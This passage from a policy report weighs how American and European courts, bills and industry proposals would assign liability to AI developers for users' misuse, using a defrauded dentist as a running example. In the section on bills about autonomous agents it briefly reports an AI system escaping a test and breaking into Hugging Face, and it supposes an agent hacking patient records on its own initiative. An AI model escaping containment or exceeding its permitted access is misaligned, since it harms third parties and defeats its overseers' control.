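A defeat for the victims would have the widest effect in the Tumbler Ridge case. If a company has no duty even after its staff have reviewed and banned an account, a victim whose attacker the staff never noticed has little hope of winning on the same theory. A victory there would matter much less to the other cases, because few victims can show that anyone at the company knew about the attacker. In the FSU case, a victory for Joshi would matter more than a defeat. OpenAI could win because the signs were too faint, but a victory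 for Joshi would suggest that a company can be at fault for failing to connect requests that look harmless separately.

Even that would not help the dentist much, because a monitor would have nothing to look for in the fraudster's requests. Ikner's alleged conversations, by contrast, returned repeatedly to guns and school shootings.

If Corley sends the Tumbler Ridge suits to British Columbia, she may never decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. If she or the Florida court refuses to dismiss a claim, that will mean only that the allegations, if proved, would support the claim. Either court's decision could influence judges elsewhere but would not bind them.

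The stalking suit could help victims of ordinary misuse more than the shooting cases could, because Doe's argument doesn't require OpenAI to have detected anything in the documents. A dentist who recognised a fraudulent email could likewise send it to the provider and ask for the account to be closed, but she would first have to find out which company's model had written the email.

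## Proposed laws on who pays for users' misuse

Judges are deciding these cases with rules developed for cars, therapists and tracking devices. Legislators, advocacy groups and investors have proposed more specific rules. Some would protect developers, and others would make them pay more often. Few would help the dentist recover the $2,000, because most of the proposals that favour victims cover much worse harms or models that act on their own.

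### A shield for developers

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, asks Congress to override many state AI laws. One of its recommendations would bar states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The dental fraud is clearly such conduct, but it is less clear whether a court order to compensate the dentist would count as penalising the provider. The law firm Alston & Bird also finds the clause's scope uncertain.

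On the narrowest reading, "penalise" covers only fines and criminal punishment, so the dentist could still sue. A somewhat broader reading would also block state laws that add to developers' ordinary liability. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, gives the example of Colorado's AI Act, which creates a duty to protect consumers from discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about them. This would not affect the dentist, who relies on much older law. But if damages count as a penalty, her claim would fail whatever the provider knew, and most of the lawsuits against OpenAI over its users' violence might fail too.

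The framework would let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against developers, including laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. Negligence and fraud law apply to everybody, so states ought to be able to keep enforcing them. However, the passage concerns the states' police powers, so it fits a suit by an attorney general better than one by a dentist. Kraus adds that "general applicability" can be a technical term for laws that don't single out a particular field. In that case, a state law specifically about AI fraud might not qualify.

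A victim could also argue that she is suing over the provider's own carelessness, not the user's crime. The judge in the AirTag case accepted a similar distinction. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) treats the boundary between these two kinds of claim as unclear. If courts accepted this argument, the shield would block few victims' claims.

The law firm Proskauer (2026) compares the White House proposal with Section 230, the 1996 statute that overrode the Prodigy ruling. Section 230 stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The proposal is worded as a limit on state penalties, but Proskauer expects it to serve a similar purpose.

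According to VentureBeat (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have protected developers from liability only if they disclosed how they train their models and what the models are meant to do. It concerned errors that arise when professionals, such as doctors, use AI to serve clients, so it would not have covered a fraudster's use of a translation.

### The gun makers' protection

The law firm Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* likens the proposed shield to the statutory defences of gun manufacturers. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes others commit with their products. The Act expressly covers damages as well as fines and penalties, whereas the White House framework mentions only penalising. This difference slightly favours the narrow reading,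 though a three-page policy document is not drafted as carefully as a statute.

The gun law has several exceptions. If Congress copied the main ones for AI, they would do little for the dentist.

| Exception for guns | Possible equivalent for AI | Would it help the dentist? |
|---|---|---|
| The seller supplied someone it knew, or should have known, was likely to use the gun in a way that risked physical injury | The provider kept serving a customer despite strong signs of physical danger | No, because she lost only money |
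| The maker or seller knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, and this caused the harm | The provider knowingly broke a law on selling AI services | Only if such a law existed and the breach caused her loss |
| A defect caused injury or property damage during foreseeable use, unless someone fired the gun as a deliberate crime | A faulty safeguard caused injury or property damage, unless the user committed a deliberate crime | No |
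| The maker or seller broke a contract or warranty with the buyer | The provider broke its contract with a customer | No, because she was not a customer |

The exception for companies that break sales or marketing laws has mattered most. Families of people killed in the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting sued Remington, the maker of the gunman's rifle, over its advertising. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court let them proceed under the state's general law against unfair trade practices, and in 2022 Remington's insurers agreed to pay $73 million. Mexico relied on the same exception in its suit against Smith & Wesson and lost. A shield for AI developers could therefore be much weaker or stronger than it first appears, depending on whether violations of ordinary consumer law fall under an exception.

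The comparison with gun makers supports arguments both for and against protecting AI developers from liability. A general-purpose model has far more harmless uses than a gun, which is a reason to give its developer at least as much protection. But an AI provider has continuing contact with the user and can close the account, while a gun maker usually sells to a dealer and has no further contact with the weapon. The AI provider therefore has less reason to claim that the crime was beyond its control.

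### Bills that would make developers pay

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills for legislators to adopt. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would classify the most capable general-purpose models as products under state law and their developers as manufacturers. That would settle a question on which American courts have disagreed. The institute's summary of the bill includes a model helping a terrorist build a bioweapon among its examples of harm, so the bill is evidently meant to cover deliberate misuse.

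Under the bill, a court deciding whether there was a defect would also have to consider whether the developer planned for foreseeable misuse, monitored use, gave people a way to report harm and investigated promptly. The plaintiff in the stalking suit against OpenAI could rely on almost all of these factors. Developers would have to keep records of the model's behaviour and of their testing for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. If those records came to include users' conversations, monitoring would intrude much more on users' privacy, because providers now commonly keep abuse logs for one to three months.

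The dentist would gain less from the bill. It leaves existing product law in place and does not mention purely financial loss, so the usual rule against claims for such loss would probably still bar hers.

If the dentist did get past that rule, another provision would make everyone in the "value chain" who helped cause the harm jointly and severally liable, so she could collect the whole sum from any of them. The bill defines a deployer broadly enough to include the fraudster, who used the model for his own purposes. Suppose a court put 90% of the blame on him and 10% on the provider. The provider would owe the dentist all $2,000 and could try to recover $1,800 from the fraudster, who has disappeared. If each party had to pay only its own share, she would get $200.

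The second model bill would impose strict liability without requiring victims to prove a defect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill would apply only when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. Fraudsters taking $2,000 from each victim would need to cheat 500,000 people in a year to reach $1 billion, and a court might not count money lost to fraud as property damage.

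The strict liability bill exempts users, even though its summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example of catastrophic harm. Other laws would still apply to the weapon's maker, but only the developer would be liable without proof of fault.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, is broader. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the draft would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, but the law firm Latham & Watkins describes this duty as one for chatbot developers. Fraud is foreseeable, so the dentist might argue that the provider had broken the duty, but her prospects would depend on whether the final law let private victims sue for financial losses. Unlike the White House, Blackburn would let states adopt stronger protections.

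An older federal bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would let individuals sue over defective AI systems in federal court. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a deployer would be liable if it intentionally misused a system contrary to its intended use. The fraudster might fit that description, but holding him liable would do little for victims when nobody can find him.

### Bills about models acting on their own

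By the autumn, the debate in Washington had turned to AI agents that attack others without anybody telling them to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His position can be reconciled with the March framework if developers must pay for what their models do unprompted but not for what criminals do with them. The dentist would then still have no claim against the provider.

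The SAFE AI Act seems to make the same division. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A clear example would be the OpenAI system that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Translating a sales email is not an unintended action, because the user asked for the translation and the developer built the model to provide it.

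The liability in the draft concerns the model's actions, and the fraud was the user's action, so it wouldn't help the dentist to argue that OpenAI or Anthropic never intended anyone to commit fraud. The fake dating profiles are a closer case because Claude itself sent the messages, but it did so as the studio intended. The draft would probably matter in a mixed case. If a fraudster told an agent to email a hundred dentists, and the agent broke into their patient records on its own initiative to make the emails more convincing, the developer might be liable for the break-in but not for the fraud.

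*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes civil penalties for violations. Such penalties normally go to the government, not to victims.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would cover deliberate misuse only when it involves hacking. It would create criminal and civil liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The dentist could benefit if somebody used an agent to break into her practice's computers, but not if an email persuaded her to send money, because that involves no hacking.

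Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further in one respect, by making developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the act would make it easier for third parties to sue when developers' agents cause harm. A victim like the dentist is a third party, but a translation that a fraudster copies into his own email program is hardly the act of an agent. The dentist would have a better argument if an agent had sent the email.

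### Safety duties that don't compensate victims

Other laws require developers to manage risks but don't compensate victims. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident.

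The statute mentions a kind of fraud, "theft by false pretense", but only where a model commits it without meaningful human oversight, and the $1 billion threshold still applies. A scam network that took $10,000 a day would need about 274 years to reach that threshold. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but fraud victims get no right to sue.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, concentrates on catastrophic risks. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The fines would not compensate victims.

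The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most powerful models, whose developers are expected to assess four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; serious cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Manipulation is the closest of these to fraud, but a few hundred misleading emails would fall well short of the scale described in the code. Developers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights, but a $2,000 loss would be unlikely to qualify.

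European law offers the dentist in Lisbon little else. The new product rules exclude purely financial loss. The European Commission also withdrew the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove carelessness involving AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law.

Several American proposals would extend the same kind of duty nationally. The draft Great American AI Act would require transparency and incident reports and suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported talks about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators called this a "duty of care", but in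 that form the government would enforce it, and victims would gain no new legal claim.

### What developers can prevent, and what they would withdraw

The usual economic case for making developers pay is that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. The Institute for Law & AI argues that those responsible for harm and most able to prevent it should bear its costs. A provider can design safeguards and close accounts, while a victim can do neither. Offenders have often spent the money or can't be found, so the victim bears the loss unless the provider pays.

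Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability discourages products whose benefits go mostly to honest users. Suppose a bulk translation feature earns its provider $3 million a year. Honest customers gain $20 million beyond what they pay, and fraudsters use the feature to steal $6 million. A check on suspicious customers would cost $1 million and halve the fraud.

| Rule | Provider's most profitable choice | Provider's profit | Net benefit to society |
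|---|---|---|---|
| The provider never pays | Keep the feature, omit the check | $3 million | $17 million |
| The provider pays for all the fraud | Withdraw the feature | $0 | $0 |
| The provider pays only if it omits the check | Keep the feature, add the check | $2 million | $19 million |

Under full liability, a provider would lose $1 million even if it used the check, so it would withdraw the feature and its customers would lose $20 million of benefits. This calculation treats the fraudsters' gains as worth nothing. A complete shield keeps the feature but gives the provider no financial reason to add a check that would cost $1 million and save $3 million.

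With these invented figures, a rule based on reasonable care works better than full liability, but that result could easily change. If the provider could raise its prices by slightly more than $1 million in total, it would keep the feature under full liability too. Raising prices is harder when customers can switch to a free downloaded model whose developer pays nothing. The rule based on reasonable care also requires an effective check and a court that can recognise one. There may be no such check when a fraudster's requests match a software firm's, and in that case the provider is not the cheapest avoider of the fraud.

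A bank may be better placed, since it sees the payment. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse up to £85,000 to most consumers and very small businesses tricked into sending money. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. Victims don't have to prove that either firm was careless or find out how the fraudster wrote the email. The scheme doesn't cover payments abroad, but it shows that lawmakers can protect fraud victims without first deciding which AI company to blame.

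Liability may also favour large firms, because legal costs don't shrink with the size of the company. A $2 million defence could bankrupt a company with $5 million in revenue but is a minor expense for one with $10 billion. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill addresses this by covering only developers of very large models and exempting the businesses that use them. Its product liability bill protects small firms less, because businesses that deploy or distribute a model could be jointly liable, and a company can count as a frontier developer because of what its model can do, even if training it took relatively little computing power.

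### The investors' proposal

*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), proposes the opposite presumption, that the user is normally liable for what a model produces at the user's request. A victim could overcome this presumption if the developer was clearly responsible, for example because it deliberately designed a product for wrongdoing. The guide also proposes giving law enforcement more resources, considering caps on damages, and making each defendant pay only its own share.

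The firm accepts that developers can change their products more easily than users can, but argues that many of the changes would be too broad. A company trying to reduce its risk almost to zero might refuse to discuss whole subjects or give only generic answers. The presumption would also let developers get weak claims dismissed before an expensive trial, which matters most to startups. The firm warns that without this protection, a "liability cartel" of large companies could dominate the market. It also thinks developers of open models would stop releasing them without the presumption, since they can't control what people do with a downloaded copy.

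Under this proposal, the dentist's claim would be against the fraudster. The firm recommends better enforcement, which would help her if the police could find him and he still had her money. Many scam centres operate from countries where neither is likely. It is also unclear whether the presumption would protect a provider whose staff had confirmed the fraud and kept serving him. The firm says there should be "clear exceptions when providers are at fault", but its example, a product designed for wrongdoing, is much narrower.

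It also proposes that developers should not face greater liability for having looked for harmful uses and built protections against them. This would help victims more, because providers would have less reason to avoid looking. But if the rule kept all of a provider's records of misuse out of court, victims would lose some of their best evidence. A narrower version could protect only providers that found a problem and acted on it promptly.

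The firm discloses that it is an investor and says it needs an AI market that people trust because its funds last 10 to 20 years. That gives it a reason to want some liability. But it also profits when companies it partly owns pay less in damages, and it has invested in Character.AI, the defendant in the Florida chatbot case. Its argument about useful products may still be right, but an investor has more reason to notice the benefits that liability would prevent than the losses that victims would bear without it.

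### The bills in December 2026

None of the American bills had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Who proposed it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National Policy Framework | White House | Recommendations to Congress, March 2026 |
| RISE Act | Senator Lummis | Introduced in June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Senators Durbin and Hawley | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Senator Blackburn | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
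| Great American AI Act | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Two model liability bills | Future of Life Institute | Templates for legislators, July 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators Hawley and Murphy | Introduced around the start of October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Representative Trahan | Draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Outline in November 2026, then a discussion draft |
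| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Introduced by early December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Trahan | Revised version, by early December 2026 |

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would rely on evaluations without binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues note that neither these bills nor the SAFE AI Act would override stronger state laws. This is a marked change from the White House framework and from the three-year suspension that Roll Call (2026) reported in June.

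*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.
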